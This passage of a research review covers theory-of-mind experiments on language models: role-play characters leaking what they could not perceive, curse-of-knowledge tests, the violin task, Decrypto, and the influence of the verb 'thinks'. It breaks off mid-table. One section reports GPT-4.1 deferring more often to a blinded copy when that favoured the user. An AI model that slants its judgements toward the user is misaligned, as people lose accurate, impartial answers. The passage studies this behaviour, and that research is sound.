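Changing only the layout raised Gemma-4-31B's leaks from 0 to 62 points. Changing the character's description had a similar effect on Qwen3.8-27B. Both results held on 96 new scenes, where the layout alone took Gemma from 0 to 96. The other four commercial models stayed at or below 1 point even with all four changes.

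Gemma-4-31B inhibits unheard speech, in Jeon and Lee's behavioural sense, in one format but not in another. A test in a single format is therefore weak evidence of whether a model will keep a character's secrets in a different game. The result also makes the change of format in Jung and colleagues' event-hiding comparison a more serious weakness, because a format change alone can have a very large effect.

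### Stating what someone knows and using it

Researchers had already found that models can say what someone knows and then fail to use that information. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 1,147 two-sentence stories written by language models, keeping only those that three human checkers approved in every respect. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story doesn't mention what Mary sees or believes, but a reader knows she can't see through the can.

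Each story comes with three questions. The first is whether Mary is likely to know about the mould. The second is whether she will pay for the chips or report them. The third includes the fact that she paid and is about whether that was reasonable. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on each.

| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
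| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o scored 15.3%, far below chance, so it was consistently judging people as if they had known the hidden fact. But in the last question, a model could take "reasonable" to mean "a good idea, all things considered", and buying mouldy chips is a bad idea whatever Mary knows. The question about what she will do avoids this ambiguity and still produces a large gap.

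Gu and colleagues then put the model's own answer about Mary's knowledge into the prompt before asking the next question. GPT-4o's score for predicting behaviour rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 67.0% to 96.9%. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step raised its score only to 62.8%. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake inside, and a neighbour sees her. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger, never considered whether the neighbour knew about the snake, and concluded that he would alert animal control.

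The reminder raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 24.9% to 84.1%, but GPT-4o's only from 15.3% to 42.2%. Models do not always use the right conclusion where it applies, even when it is in the prompt.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) examines whether models lack the ability to apply such conclusions or have it and fail to use it. On the SimpleToM stories, Llama-3.1-8B recognised what people knew 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%. On another collection, about mental states that change over several scenes, the best of three small models scored only 42.2% even when given a table of the correct states. The improvement after a reminder suggests that models have an ability they do not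 use unprompted, but the low score with the table could reflect a real limit.

### Suppression, an unused rule or storytelling

Zhang's leaks might have a similar explanation. The model may have learned that a character can't report speech she didn't hear, but fail to apply that rule when it writes her reply. If so, having the model identify what she perceived before it writes her reply should help.

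Zhang tried this with a prompt, similar to SimToM, that asks the model to list only what the character can perceive and understand, then answer from the list. The prompt cut net use by about 65% in the first study. Four models, including Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, wrote accurate lists and then leaked almost nothing in their answers, as the unused-rule explanation predicts.

But six models often listed unheard speech as something the character had heard. Only two of the 11 had done badly on the direct question about hearing, so at least four could say that the character hadn't heard the speech but still listed it as heard. Adding a rule that a character knows only what she could perceive and understand had a limited effect. It lowered net use by about 20 points, from above 80, and permitted use by 9.

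A similar test uses facts that models learned in training. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) had models play characters such as Shakespeare and asked about things those characters couldn't know. A model might say, as Shakespeare, that it has never heard of Beth Harmon, the heroine of *The Queen's Gambit*, and then correctly name the man who taught her chess. GPT-4o declined to answer such factual questions only 10.4% of the time when they were asked in a separate conversation, but 80.6% of the time when it had just answered whether the character knew the person.

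Han and colleagues attribute the leaks to a failure to suppress stored knowledge. They warn that GPT-4o may have declined in the second condition merely to stay consistent with its previous answer. That concern is fair, but applying a known rule would also involve using a previous conclusion, so the result fits the unused-rule explanation at least as well as theirs.

Another of their results suggests that models may misunderstand the task. GPT-5.5 recognised the character's limit but ignored it on 4.5% of questions about modern things, compared with 87.8% of questions about people from outside the character's world. The first kind includes asking Shakespeare what he does when his smartphone battery dies. The second includes asking who taught Beth Harmon chess, which could be an ordinary quiz question. The prompt asked for "the correct answer" as well as the answer the character would give.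 A model that treated the second kind of question as a quiz would not be trying to suppress the answer.

Zhang attributes this behavior to what models have learned from fiction. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe things the characters fail to notice. A model that continues a scene in the same way would treat all the information as available. To test this, Zhang asked models to write the character's line as the author of the scene. Net use was 76 points for foreign speech and 81 for unheard speech, compared with 82 and 87 in ordinary role-play. When the models wrote as narrators, who are allowed to know everything, the figures were 95 and 97.

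As this explanation predicts, authors and role-players scored similarly, but this is weak evidence for it. An author writing a line for someone who knows no Spanish should also leave out the mirror. The change of instructions may have had little effect on how the models did the task, in which case the scores would be similar whatever caused the leaks.

An earlier experiment suggests that models find it easier to write from an all-knowing position. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared conversations written entirely by one model with conversations between two copies that each knew only their own character's goals and secrets. With GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, characters achieved their goals more fully when one model wrote both sides. In bargaining scenes, these characters always reached a deal, while the separate copies tended to leave when agreement looked unlikely. The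 study didn't measure whether characters revealed things they couldn't know, so it shows only that characters act differently when one model writes both of them.

Storytelling also can't explain every case in which a model's information distorts its judgment of what other people understand. Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, gave models transcripts of two people discussing a route on slightly different maps. Without being asked to play a character or write a story, the models had to judge whether both people took a phrase such as "the parked van" to mean the same landmark. Qwen3-VL-8B detected 67.7% of the failures to agree from the transcript alone, but only 51.8% when it also saw both maps. The maps improved its overall performance but made it more likely to assume that the speakers understood each other.

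The main evidence for failed suppression is that some models keep leaking hidden information after being told plainly what the character can't understand. The reply about the parking lot fits this explanation, because the character reveals the information just after denying that she understood it. The format results are harder to explain this way. Gemma-4-31B was given the same sentence about the glove and the same information about who could hear it in both layouts, so the hidden fact could compete with the right answer each time. The new layout may have made the limit less noticeable, but then the main problem would be that the model didn't use the limit.

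Extended reasoning should help a model that has learned a rule but fails to apply it. It helped Claude Sonnet 5.5, and it reduced Qwen3.8-27B's leaks of unheard speech from 73 to 18 points. But across seven open-weight models, it made no reliable difference when the speech was in a language the character did not understand. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse, from 63 to 89. In one scene, it noted in its reasoning that two people were gossiping in a language foreign to the character, and the character then said where the wallet was.

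No single explanation covers all these models. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B stop leaking once they have listed what the character perceived, so they seem best described as having the rule but not using it. For models that leak even after stating the limits of what the character perceived, a failure to suppress the information remains plausible, but their replies alone can't establish it.

### Giving the model only what the character observes

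A game designer can avoid the problem without determining its cause by withholding from the model what the character could not perceive. Zhang's *character view* does this using the game's record of who can perceive what. It leaves events the character can perceive unchanged and replaces the others with whatever the character could observe. If Alex hides a glove out of the character's sight, the model reads only that Alex appears to put something away.

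In the second study, the character view reduced average net use from 60.7 points to zero, while permitted use stayed about the same. The hidden facts also stopped influencing where characters searched. Deleting the whole event prevented leaks too, but it can leave a character unaware that anything happened. Characters then reported the part they could have observed in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% under the character view.

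Asking the model to do the filtering was less reliable. In one case, Qwen3.8-27B reduced a remark to "Casey says something in Japanese" even though the character knew Japanese. Its rate of permitted use for this kind of speech fell from 86% to zero.

The character view depends on an accurate record of what each character can perceive. A game may have such a record, but a novel does not. For characters from books, *Staying In Character* (Tang et al., 2026) describes a memory system that retrieves only facts the character could plausibly know from the text. Neither method counts as inhibition by Jeon and Lee's standard.

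### Agents who know more than their partners

Filtering helps when a model plays a character who lacks some information. It can't help when the model plays an agent who legitimately knows more than its partner and has to explain something to them, because the agent needs the information and must also remember that the partner lacks it.

Baek, Liu and Ukpong (2025), in *Emergence*, tested this in simulated rooms. A Leader who knew the position of every object had to guide a Follower to a target, such as an apple. The Follower could see no further than two metres. Gemini 2.5 Flash played both parts in 100 tasks. The Leader succeeded in 35% of the tasks, but the Follower reached the target in only 17%. In one failure, the Leader told the Follower to move left but meant the Leader's own left, and the Follower obeyed and hit a wall.

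Baek and colleagues attribute the difference between 35% and 17% to the curse of knowledge, but they can't isolate that cause. A fully sighted agent working alone succeeded in only 16% of the tasks, so some Followers would probably have failed even with perfect directions. One model also wrote both parts, with both views in its context and an instruction to keep them separate, which differs from having two agents with different information.

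Followers asked an average of 2.00 questions in successful attempts and 0.99 in failed ones. Baek and colleagues conclude that asking questions caused the success, but they did not measure how the same team performed with and without questions. Questions may have helped, since a Follower who asks where the table is gives the Leader a reason to consider what the Follower can see. But the Follower might also have asked more useful questions in rooms that were easier to navigate.

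In a larger experiment, *Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026) gave each agent its own conversation history and adapted a game in which three agents defuse a bomb. One can see the bomb but can't hear, another has the manual but can communicate only by gestures, and the third can cut the wires but can't see. GPT-5.6-Luna solved 90% of the puzzles when a single agent had all the information and could cut the wires, but 41% as a team of three. Across seven models, success ranged from 20% to 86%, and *Sanzaru* attributed about 60% of 771 failures to communication.

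Many of those failures have little to do with the curse of knowledge. For example, the team has to invent a code for its gestures and sometimes runs out of time. Agents also tried to send messages their teammates could not receive, such as speaking to the one who can't hear, even though their instructions described everyone's role. This is closer to Zhang's results. GPT-5.6-Luna did not succeed more often when it was reminded that teammates can receive messages only through senses they have, or when it was given a more detailed hint that prescribed a procedure.

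## The curse-of-knowledge test given to adults and to recent models

Adults rarely fail a standard false-belief question, so scoring their answers as right or wrong can't show whether their own knowledge slightly distorts their judgement. Birch and Bloom (2007), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*, asked adults for probabilities instead and found this distortion. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot gave the same task to OpenAI's GPT-5, which showed no such bias. That paper appears in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), the proceedings of a workshop on AI and theory of mind. GPT-5 may have suppressed a tendency to answer from its own knowledge, or it may never have had that tendency. Its training data may also have included many similar stories.

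### Vicki's violin

Four containers stand in a row: blue, purple, red and green. Vicki puts her violin in the blue one and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container, then rearranges all four so that the red one stands where the blue one was. Participants gave the percent chance that Vicki would look first in each container when she came back.

The best answer is the blue container, where Vicki left the violin. But the red one is a reasonable second guess even for someone thinking only about Vicki, because she might go straight to the spot where the blue one used to be. Birch and Bloom suspected that people's own knowledge would affect their answers most when they knew the violin was somewhere Vicki might plausibly look. To test this, they varied one sentence between groups.

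| Where Denise moved the violin, as the story put it | Participants | Chance of looking in red | Chance of looking in blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Another container" | 56 | 23% | 71% |
| The purple container | 43 | 19% | Not reliably different from 71% |
| The red container | 51 | 34% | 59% |

Vicki believes the same thing in all three versions. Yet people who knew that the violin was in the red container rated that container 11 points higher than did people who knew only that the violin had moved. Knowing that it was in the purple container had no reliable effect on the ratings for purple or blue. Birch and Bloom concluded that adults' knowledge biases their judgement of a false belief, and that plausibility determines how much. But the purple ratings were so low that a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

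*Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* raises the possibility that, if adults show the curse-of-knowledge bias, some of children's errors come from a stronger version of it.

### A smaller effect in larger samples

In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) originally wanted to use the violin task to measure how well individual adults reason about other minds. Their first experiment found no effect of knowledge, so they ran six more, with 3,074 students and online workers in total.

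In six of the seven experiments, people who knew that the violin was in the red container rated red 2 to 11 points higher than people who knew only that it had moved. In the remaining experiment, the difference was close to zero. The combined effect was *d* = 0.20, compared with 0.47 in the original study, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual ratings. The effect of plausibility, which compares people who knew the violin was in red with people who knew it was in purple, shrank from 0.65 to 0.24. In the largest experiment, which had 917 participants and varied the order of the containers, knowing that the violin was in red raised ratings of red by between five and six points.

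With about 50 people per group, the original study had about a 17% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.20. A reliable test would need 394 people per group. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt therefore consider their results a failure to replicate the original, even though the effects were in the same direction.

They also doubt that ratings of the red container measure only the influence of people's own knowledge. In one version of one of their experiments, Denise rearranged the containers, but the story did not mention her moving the violin. Participants still gave red 29%, not reliably less than the 33% from people who knew the violin was there. In the pooled data, people who knew the violin was in red did not rate blue reliably lower than people who knew only that it had moved.

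*A curse of knowledge or a curse of uncertainty?* (Samuel, 2023) lists several other studies that found the bias in similar tasks. One of them, *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?* (Farrar and Ostojić, 2018), included three experiments with more than 1,300 participants in total. In two of his own experiments, Samuel compared people who knew which box a ball was in with people who knew only that someone had moved it. The second group gave more probability to boxes that the story had never mentioned. He suggests that people's own perspective may intrude more when they are uncertain. Adults probably have a small bias, but it depends heavily on the details of the task.

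### GPT-5 and GPT-4o

Yongsatianchot turned the picture story into text. In one version, Alice puts her violin in the blue container and goes outside to play. Her sister Beth moves the violin to the red container and rearranges the containers. The model must then give the percentage chance that Alice will look first in each container, with the percentages adding up to 100. As in the original experiment, the three conditions differ only in what the model is told about the violin's new location.

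Yongsatianchot tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Varying the names, colours and objects and repeating each prompt five times produced 1,350 answers, 270 from each of the five setups.

GPT-5 gave the blue container about 100% and the red container 0% in every condition, at every effort level. GPT-4o-mini gave blue only 12–35%. It mostly divided the probability among the containers as if asked where the violin might be.

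GPT-4o showed the opposite of a curse of knowledge. It gave blue a probability of about 77% when the story named the violin's new location, but 43% when the story said only that the violin had moved. In the second case, 70% of its answers tracked where the violin could be. If knowing the new location had interfered with judging Alice's belief, leaving it out should have helped. It did help the adults in Hartwright and colleagues' experiment, who made fewer errors when a story was vague about where someone had put the money. GPT-4o's answers look more like those of Samuel's participants, who also spread their probabilities when they didn't know where the ball was. GPT-4o failed to answer from Alice's point of view, but it is hard to call this a failure to suppress a known location, because the story hadn't given one.

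When the story did name the location, GPT-4o nearly always put 100% on either blue or the container that now stood in blue's old place. It gave blue about the same average probability whether the violin was in that container or another, so the violin's real location seems to have added little to the error.

Yongsatianchot concludes that GPT-5 lacks a human bias and might therefore misjudge how people think. He compares GPT-5 with the 2007 figures, but Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt estimate that the bias is less than half as large. GPT-5 differs from adults more obviously in its certainty. It gave blue 100%, while adults gave it 71% when they didn't know where the violin was and 59% when they knew it was in red. Most of the 41-point gap between GPT-5 and the adults who knew therefore has nothing to do with knowing the violin's location.

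GPT-5 partly predicted this difference. When Yongsatianchot also asked it how the average person would answer, it predicted 80–85% for blue. Between 15% and 21% of its written reasoning mentioned that participants' own knowledge might affect their ratings.

### What GPT-5's result could mean

By Jeon and Lee's behavioural definition, GPT-5 inhibited its knowledge of the violin's location in every condition where it was told the location. But the result would be the same if that knowledge had never competed with Alice's belief. If GPT-5 had to suppress this knowledge, we might expect it to assign some probability to the red container at low reasoning effort, but it assigned none. This is only weak evidence that the knowledge did not compete, because GPT-5 can reason before it answers even at low effort.

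The scale also hides small effects. Birch and Bloom's test can detect small shifts because people spread their ratings across the containers, so a few points can move from one to another. GPT-5's ratings were already at the ends of the scale. A model with a very slight tendency to answer "red" could still write 0% every time, because the percentages it writes don't measure how close it came to giving a different answer. Researchers could measure this tendency more finely in open models by comparing the probability of "red" as the next word across the three conditions.

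Familiarity with false-belief stories could also explain the result. When GPT-5 predicted human answers, it cited research in 46–62% of its reasoning traces, such as studies in which 80–90% of people supposedly choose the original container. Such citations are to be expected when the question is about human participants, so they don't show that GPT-5 was recalling research when it answered for itself. It also doesn't seem to have remembered Birch and Bloom's results, or its predictions would have been lower. The studies it cited typically used two containers. But a model can do well on this experiment without remembering it, because the right answer in the usual false-belief story is the place where the character left the object, and that is also the right answer for Alice.

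The violin story is also easy because the prompt contains the answer. A model can answer by finding the line where Alice puts the violin away and reporting the container. Setting aside a fact is harder when the story doesn't state what someone without that fact would think.

### Recovering an earlier guess in Decrypto

Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, built a test of this kind from a board game. Two teammates, Alice and Bob, share four secret keywords, such as "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane". On each turn, Alice gives three hints that should tell Bob which keywords she means, and in what order, without giving them away to an eavesdropper, Eve. After each turn, Eve learns the number of the keyword that each hint referred to. If the hints for the third keyword have been "lightning" and "Zeus", she may suspect that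 it has to do with storms.

The researchers used the game to adapt a test in which a child opens a box of Smarties and finds pencils inside. The child then has to say what she thought was in the box before she opened it, and what another child would think. In Decrypto, the model playing Eve received three separate prompts:

1. It guessed the four keywords.
2. It read the real keywords and had to say what it had thought they were before. This measures *representational change*, the ability to recognise that one's own belief has changed.
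3. It read the real keywords and had to say what a second eavesdropper would have thought they were before learning them. This is the false-belief test.

Lupu and colleagues included only turns where the first guess was wrong. In the weak version of each test, any answer that differed from the real keywords counted as correct. In the strong version, the answer had to match the model's first guess.

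Most models did well on the weak tests, but no model scored above 10% on the strong ones. The models tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and OpenAI's o1, both long since replaced by newer ones. Llama 3.1-70B, an older model without reasoning training, did slightly better than both on the weak tests.

The scores on the weak test show that models rarely repeated the exact answer they had read, but it could still have influenced them. Suppose Eve first guesses "sun", "music", "storm" and "bird", then reads the real keywords and claims to have thought "star", "music", "thunder" and "bird". She has replaced two of her guesses with real keywords, but her answer still differs from the real set, so it passes the weak test.

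The strong scores are hard to interpret for a different reason. The prompts were independent, so a model answering the second one had no record of its first guess and had to work it out again. A single wrong word would make it fail, even if that word was unrelated to the real keywords. On the false-belief test, a second eavesdropper could also reasonably guess something different from the first. To separate unstable guessing from a curse of knowledge, researchers could ask for the first guess twice, wording the question differently each time, and see how often the answer changes. They could also check whether the wrong answers move towards the real keywords.

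Another Decrypto test gives better evidence of a curse of knowledge. After choosing her hints, Alice had to predict what Eve would guess. Eve guessed the code correctly on about 52% of turns, but every model except Llama predicted that she would do so on nearly every turn. They predicted this even on the first turn, when Eve had seen no earlier hints and could only guess at random. Emphasising in the prompt that Eve did not know the keywords made no difference. The codes were obvious to Alice because she knew the keywords, and the models judged Eve as if she knew them too. They also did not act on the prediction, since an Alice who expects Eve to guess the code should choose different hints.

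### Deciding as if a fact were unknown

In Decrypto, a model has to reconstruct a guess about words. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, could work out what decision they would have made without knowing a particular fact.

The researchers adapted 65 scenarios from a dataset by Tamkin and colleagues. Each scenario called for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. It had eight versions that named the person's race and gender, and a blinded version that named neither. With the blinded version, the researchers can see what the same model decides when it really lacks this information, which they can never do with a human participant.

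They measured each decision by its log-odds,

L = ln(P(yes) / P(no)),

and took the absolute difference in L between the informed and blinded versions. An average difference of zero would mean that naming race and gender changed nothing. A difference of 3.85 is large enough to turn even odds into a 98% chance of "yes".

| Instruction added to the informed version | Qwen2.5-7B: average difference from blinded decision | GPT-4.1: average difference from blinded decision |
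|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer from a redacted copy later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models' decisions further from the blinded ones. Asking them to decide as if they didn't know the person's race and gender had the largest effect. Christian and Mazor compare this to hindsight bias in people, who are poor at estimating what they would have thought before learning how something turned out.

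The result shows that these models were bad at simulating their own ignorance, but it is less clear that the fact they were supposed to ignore was responsible. With the redacted copy, race and gender no longer had a reliable overall effect on the answers, yet the answers were still far from the blinded ones. The instructions may have changed the models' willingness to say "yes". A useful control would add the same instruction to a scenario that never mentioned race or gender, to test whether the instruction alone changes the decision.

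Christian and Mazor gave the models a remedy that people don't have, a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When the researchers supplied the copy's answer to a correctly redacted scenario, the models mostly adopted it, and their decisions came closer to the blinded ones than with no instruction. This applies event hiding to the model's own knowledge, since the model consults a copy that never received a fact instead of having to suppress it.

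The models deferred to their blinded copies less often when the user had a stake in the answer. In 60 disputes between the user and someone else, GPT-4.1 followed its blinded copy 83% of the time when the copy's answer favored the user and 76% when it didn't. The model already had an unbiased answer, so the remaining bias can't be entirely due to a failure to simulate not knowing which side was the user's. Simply telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it biased against the user.

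This experiment and Decrypto show that the violin task leaves out much of what makes ignorance hard to simulate. Neither tested GPT-5, so they don't show that a model can pass the violin task and fail the other two.

### What reasoning improved

The models that do best on false-belief questions are often *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out a chain of thought before answering. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) compared several of them on standard and altered stories. Claude got the standard Sally–Anne questions right with its reasoning on or off, so those questions couldn't show whether reasoning helped.

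The altered stories are based on an idea from the psychologist Tomer Ullman, who found in 2023 that small changes to familiar tests made GPT-3 fail. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories in case Ullman's were in the models' training data. The table gives the average score on the two questions about each story, where 1 is fully correct.

| What is different about the story | Claude, no reasoning | Claude, reasoning | GPT-5, high effort |
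|---|---|---|---|
| Toys are in a shoe box with a misleading label, but the box is see-through | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| A driver sees a road sign but can't read | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A friend has told the character what is in the shoe box | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The character put the toys in and wrote the label himself | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Someone moves a flower from a see-through bag to an aquarium | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
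| Someone moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone phones the character about moving the flower | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

Reasoning clearly helped Claude, though the test had only 14 questions. Except for the road sign, every change gives the character access to the truth, so the typical mistake is to give the familiar false-belief answer when the character is not mistaken. The test therefore shows that reasoning can help a model resist a familiar answer, but it provides little evidence about whether reasoning helps a model disregard reality when a character is mistaken.

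The two stories about moving a flower in plain view are the most informative about the effect of familiarity. When Adu comes back, he should be able to see the flower on the suitcase. In its reasoning, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that he would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think the models failed because they couldn't picture the scene, but Claude's description fits pattern-matching at least as well. The stories could also be clearer, since they end with the statement that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away and never mention him looking around the room. De Haan and colleagues don't report human answers that would show whether people find the intended answer obvious.

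They also reproduce results that Hyunwoo Kim and other researchers published in 2025 for a rewritten version of ToMi, including results for both kinds of belief question.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |
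| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

At high reasoning effort, o3-mini made almost no errors on false-belief questions, but it lost as much on true-belief questions as it gained, so its total number of errors did not change. Extra effort did improve o1's average, mainly by recovering some of its true-belief score. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more robust without giving them a new kind of theory of mind. That conclusion fits the results on the altered stories reasonably well, but on this version of ToMi the improvement was much smaller than the false-belief scores suggest.

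In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) tested whether reasoning helps models act on what others believe. The 28 models played a game in which they watched objects move between containers and then learned who would have to name the contents of one. The model could tell a player what was in the container or ask a player about it, losing half a point either way, or it could pass and lose nothing. If a teammate already had the right belief, the best move was to pass.

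Without written reasoning, models tended to tell the answer whether or not anyone needed it, even if that helped an opponent. Reasoning helped most with holding back these unnecessary messages, but better inhibition may not explain the improvement. In another experiment, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, and models without reasoning improved from 64% to 97% at deciding whether a teammate needed help. They could hold back once they were given the relevant beliefs, so their main difficulty was probably working out those beliefs in a form they could act on. Yet when Ackerman asked directly about a teammate's false belief, six models without reasoning named it correctly 99.7% of the time.

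Models without reasoning had the most trouble recognising their own ignorance. If the model's player left the room while others stayed behind, someone could have changed the contents of the container, so the right move was to ask a teammate. None of these models did notably better than chance at this, although the newest ones were as good as people at tracking what others knew. With reasoning, some models reached human performance on this task too.

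## Outdated information and characters who did see the change

A character who moves an object knows where it is afterwards. Yet in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026), the open model Olmo2 13b often favoured the object's old location when asked about such a character's belief. Weak inhibition of the model's own knowledge can't explain this outdated-value error, because a model that simply reported the object's current location would also be reporting the character's belief correctly.

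In one of the stories, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. The usual question is about David, but Rivière and colleagues changed the name in the last sentence to ask about Marta, for whom the correct answer is always the fridge. In a matched version, David watches her move the wine before he goes out, which changes his belief but not Marta's.

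There are 192 stories, made from 12 scenarios with 16 versions each. The versions differ in whether David sees the move, in the order in which the story mentions the two places, and in whether the last sentence says that a character "thinks" the wine is somewhere or "goes to get" it. The model completes that sentence, and the researchers compare the probabilities of the two places:

L = log₂(P(old place) / P(new place))

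L is zero when the two places are equally likely, and each one-point increase doubles the odds of the old place. L should always be negative for Marta.

| Change to the story or question | Change in L | Odds of the old place |
|---|---|---|
| David misses the move instead of seeing it | +1.35 | About 2.5 times higher |
| "Marta thinks" replaces "Marta goes to get" | +3.19 | About 9 times higher |

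The paper's labels for its reference categories would reverse both effects, but its description of the results supports the direction given here. David's ignorance affected the answer about Marta, but the verb affected it more. When the question contained "Marta thinks", the model preferred the garage on average. Of the seven models in the study, only Pythia 14m, which is roughly a thousand times smaller, did the same.

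Olmo2 13b still tracked where the wine was. When Rivière and colleagues had it complete plain statements about an object's location at the start or end of a story, it did better than on false-belief questions, and it reached that level earlier in training. It could also name the person who moved the object, but it tended to name the same person when asked who had first put the object away, so its correct answers may reflect only a general preference for Marta's name.

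The researchers also tested copies of the model saved during training. Late in the first stage of training, accuracy suddenly dropped on true-belief questions with "thinks" and rose on false-belief questions without it. Rivière and colleagues attribute the drop to over-reliance on surface features such as the verb. In both cases the model was naming the old place more often, so some of the apparent progress on false beliefs may come from that shift.

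### The word "thinks"

The verb has a similar effect on many other models and on people. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 41 open-weight models the 192 stories with the usual question about the first character. They compared the results with answers from 613 people, who each read one story.

In 14 of the models (34%), the preference for the old place depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move. The best models answered 74.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.7% for people. The average model answered 56.4% correctly, not far above chance. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters.

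Using the word "thinks" made the old place a more likely answer whether or not the character had seen the move. The odds of that answer were about 2.8 times higher in people and 2.9 in the median model. The effect was stronger in larger models.

Trott and colleagues suggest a linguistic explanation. A speaker who is sure the book is in the box would normally say John *knows* it is there, so "John thinks the book is in the box" hints that it may not be. Linguists call this hint an *anti-presupposition*. A model could learn the association from ordinary text, where "thinks" often introduces something doubtful or false. The association makes models more accurate on false-belief questions but less accurate on true-belief ones.

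The verb's effect on people fell in the middle of the range for models, but what the character had seen affected people much more than it affected any model. Trott and colleagues conclude that exposure to language could in principle account for people's response to "thinks", but not for their sensitivity to what others know. They tested no closed commercial models, so the second part of that conclusion may not hold for the strongest systems.

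In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 open-weight models on the same stories. They report accuracy for four sizes of OLMo 2, the family that includes Olmo2 13b, at the end of the main training stage. The table converts those figures into the share of answers that named the old place. A perfect model would score 100% when the character missed the move and 0% when the character saw it.

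| Model size (parameters) | "Goes to get": missed the move | "Goes to get": saw the move | "Thinks": missed the move | "Thinks": saw the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 23% | 29% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 0% | 56% | 31% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 10% | 94% | 81% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 25% | 98% | 65% |

With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model got 94% of the false-belief questions right, but it also named the old place for 81% of the characters who had watched the move. What the character saw made a difference of only 12.5 points. With "goes to get", the false-belief score was much lower, but the difference was 44 points. Both this model and the largest one distinguished less well between the two kinds of character under the wording that produced the better false-belief score. This was not true of the 7-billion-parameter model, which hardly ever named the old place unless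 the question contained "thinks".

Across all 17 models, false-belief scores rose with model size and true-belief scores fell. Adults also find the true-belief versions slightly harder, but the difference is far smaller. Instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, weakened the effect of the verb, and training for reasoning strengthened it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured the probability of the next word, so the reasoning models couldn't reason before answering. However, o3-mini had shown the same imbalance on ToMi even when it could reason at length.

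OLMo 2 is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched its training data and did not find the stories. It may still have learned the general pattern of a Sally–Anne story from that data. The researchers therefore tested the verb's influence more directly in the instruction-trained 7-billion-parameter model. They took the difference between the model's internal states at the end of "thinks" and "goes to get" versions of the same stories, and added it while the model processed a "goes to get" version of a different scenario. This raised false-belief accuracy and lowered true-belief accuracy, while subtracting the difference had the opposite effect.

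However, adding the difference to false-belief questions that already contained "thinks" lowered accuracy, perhaps because it disrupted a model that was already near its ceiling. The intervention is still good evidence that something associated with the verb moves answers towards the old place. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude only that the verb and familiar story patterns can help or hinder the models' reasoning about beliefs, not that the models have no real ability to reason this way.

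### Transparent containers

Researchers had seen outdated-value errors in earlier models. In early 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass false-belief tests about as well as nine-year-old children. Ullman (2023) replied in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He altered the stories so that the character would know the truth, and gave them to GPT-3.5, the best of the models Kosinski had tested.

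In the original story about a moved object, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. The table shows the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to the cat's original location in four altered versions of the story.

| Alteration | "Thinks that the cat is…" | "Will look for the cat…" |
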